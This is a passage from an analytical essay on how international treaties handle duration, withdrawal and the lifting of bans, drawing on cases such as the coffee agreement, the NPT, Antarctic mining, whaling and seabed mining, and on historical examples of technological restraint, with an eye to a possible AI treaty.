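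Most of the agreements had a limited duration. The share was over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones, according to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*. In the whole sample, 70% had withdrawal clauses, which let a state leave for good, and 19% had escape clauses, which let a state set aside some obligations temporarily while remaining a member. An agreement could have both. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no time limit and neither kind of clause.

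Koremenos explains time limits by the fact that governments often cannot predict how an agreement will turn out. According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), governments use time limits more when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when renegotiating costs more. One of her examples is the 1962 coffee agreement, which divided the export market into national quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected to grow much more coffee. A permanent division would have been very hard to agree on, but everyone could accept a temporary one. Later agreements changed the quotas, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

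Koremenos therefore objects to counting every expired treaty as a failure. Several short agreements can keep cooperation going for decades, and some agreements end because they have solved the problem. Time limits also seem to speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a time limit took twice as long to negotiate.

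A lapsed ban on a planetary-scale technology could do far more damage than a lapsed coffee quota. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, shows one way to set a time limit without having the ban lapse automatically. In 1968 some governments did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years from when it took effect. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a formal vote.

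Exit rules vary widely too. A state can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, as Huikuri (2023) points out. To leave the Paris climate agreement, a state had to wait three years and then give a year's notice. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep protecting existing foreign investments for 20 years.

Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice for leaving an AI treaty, which is also the most common notice period in environmental treaties. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental treaties from 1994 to 2014. About 34% required exactly 12 months, just over a quarter required less, and about 2%, or a dozen treaties, required more. Around 36% gave no period, which may mean that a state cannot lawfully leave.

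A longer notice period for leaving a treaty gives other members time to respond and reduces what a state can gain from a sudden exit. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that long notice periods are more common where states have a reason to cheat. Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign treaties with notice periods above a year, but their study covered only a dozen treaties, too few to settle the matter.

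### How often states leave

States withdraw much less often than the number of exit clauses might suggest. In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or around 26 a year. Many of those agreements had dozens of parties. A 2019 study by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from nearly 500 international organisations since 1945.

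Helfer (2005) sees an exit clause as insurance, because governments may promise more if they know they can leave. But they can also threaten to leave to get their way. A low number of exits does not prove that states keep their promises, since a government can stay in a treaty and secretly break it. Some states also return after leaving. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although it had no exit clause, and later came back. The other members treated them as having been inactive.

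States have recently withdrawn from weapons bans as well as from organisations. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, because they feared Russia. The treaty required only six months' notice, unless the departing state was already at war. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that one departure does not necessarily bring an organisation closer to its end, since many can manage without an average member, but the United States is not an average member.

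### Three rules for lifting a ban

An exit clause lets one state leave a treaty and a time limit ends it for every member, but neither sets out how members can lift a ban once the danger has passed. Finke found no treaty in his AI-related survey that specified when its purpose would be achieved, though some treaties have detailed voting rules for lifting a ban.

In 1988 governments adopted a convention to regulate mining in Antarctica, but France and Australia refused to join, and in 1991 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty agreed to ban mining instead. The ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it ends in 2048. Until 2048, lifting it requires the agreement of all the consultative parties, the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs.

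From 2048, any consultative party can call a conference to review the mining ban. An amendment lifting the ban would need a majority of all the parties, including at least 20 of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force. The amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the consultative parties had ratified it, including all 26 of those states, so each of them would have a veto. But if the amendment had not taken effect within three years of being adopted, any party could give notice and leave the treaty two years later.

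The whaling moratorium had a review date and no such complicated procedure. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. That was 78% of the votes cast, just above the required three quarters. The Commission was to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. Its scientists developed a cautious method for calculating catches, but members never agreed on how to put it into practice.

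New catch limits also need three quarters of the votes, so a minority can keep the moratorium in place. Weitzman's rule for cooling, by contrast, would require a large majority to increase cooling but let a small minority reduce it. The voting rule is not the only reason the whaling moratorium has lasted. In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling, and it lost by 41 votes to 27, so it would have failed under a simple majority too.

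Countries that disliked the moratorium could also opt out of it or leave the International Whaling Commission. A member that objects to a decision in time is not bound by it, and Norway used this right to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Unlike a ban on stratospheric aerosols, the moratorium can still do much good despite a few exceptions, because each country catches only a limited number of whales.

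Unlike in the Antarctic case, failure to agree can help those who want to mine the deep seabed. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, nobody may mine the seabed beyond national waters without permission from the International Seabed Authority. Its 36-member Council must adopt mining regulations by consensus. But if its expert commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority and a majority in each of several groups of members. If the Council does not decide in time, the application normally counts as approved.

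In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Council two years to complete its regulations. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline. The clause then required it to consider any application even if the regulations were unfinished, but members disagree about whether it could refuse one. By the end of 2025 about 40 countries supported a moratorium or a pause.

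The United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company applied within days. In January 2026 the US government let companies seek exploration and mining approval together, and The Metals Company submitted a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. A moratorium adopted by the Authority could not by itself stop the United States from approving that application.

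### Technologies that people declined

Much restraint happens without a treaty, so it leaves no treaty text or list of members to study. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas discusses a wide range of examples, including projects that governments dropped early and weapons that they built and later gave up. AI Impacts, a research group, has compiled an openly incomplete list of technologies that people slowed or avoided even though somebody had a strong incentive to pursue them. Maas and AI Impacts both looked for examples in the historical record because there is no register of possible technologies from which to draw a random sample.

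The recurring reasons are cost, fear of accidents, moral objections, public opposition and doubts about military value. Regulation can also hold back a technology more than anyone intended. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts mentions vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. A 1979 US rule, adopted after safety concerns about earlier products, discouraged human trials until the government revoked it in 2006.

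Societies often abandon a technology for several reasons at once. From 1961 to 1973 the United States carried out 27 nuclear tests in Project Plowshare, a program to use explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The gas was slightly radioactive and hard to sell, and people living near the sites objected. In 1974 Colorado voters changed the state's constitution to require a statewide vote before any nuclear explosion there. The project ended a few years later. Its end would count as restraint if opposition stopped it, but not if the project would have closed anyway for lack of customers.

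Such cases can make restraint look more common than it is, while technologies that nobody attempted make it look rarer. Suppose engineers could have developed 100 dangerous technologies. They developed 70 and publicly abandoned 10 that would have lost money. They also publicly abandoned five profitable ones because of the danger, and never attempted another 15 for the same reason, leaving no record. A historian who counts every public abandonment as restraint will find 15 cases among 85 known technologies, or 18%. One who doesn't count the unprofitable projects as restraint will find five, or 6%. The true figure is 20%. The first historian comes closer only because wrongly counting the unprofitable projects happens to nearly offset missing the unattempted ones.

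The count of attempts is more complete for nuclear weapons than for most technologies, because governments and intelligence agencies watched for them. The political scientist Philipp Bleek found that about 30 states had at least explored the idea, 17 had actively pursued it and ten had built a bomb. One of those ten, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons. Among the states that stopped before building a bomb, some did so because of pressure from allies, some because the work was expensive or difficult, and Iraq after Israeli and American attacks and UN inspections. The count still misses any government that considered a bomb and decided against it before anyone else noticed.
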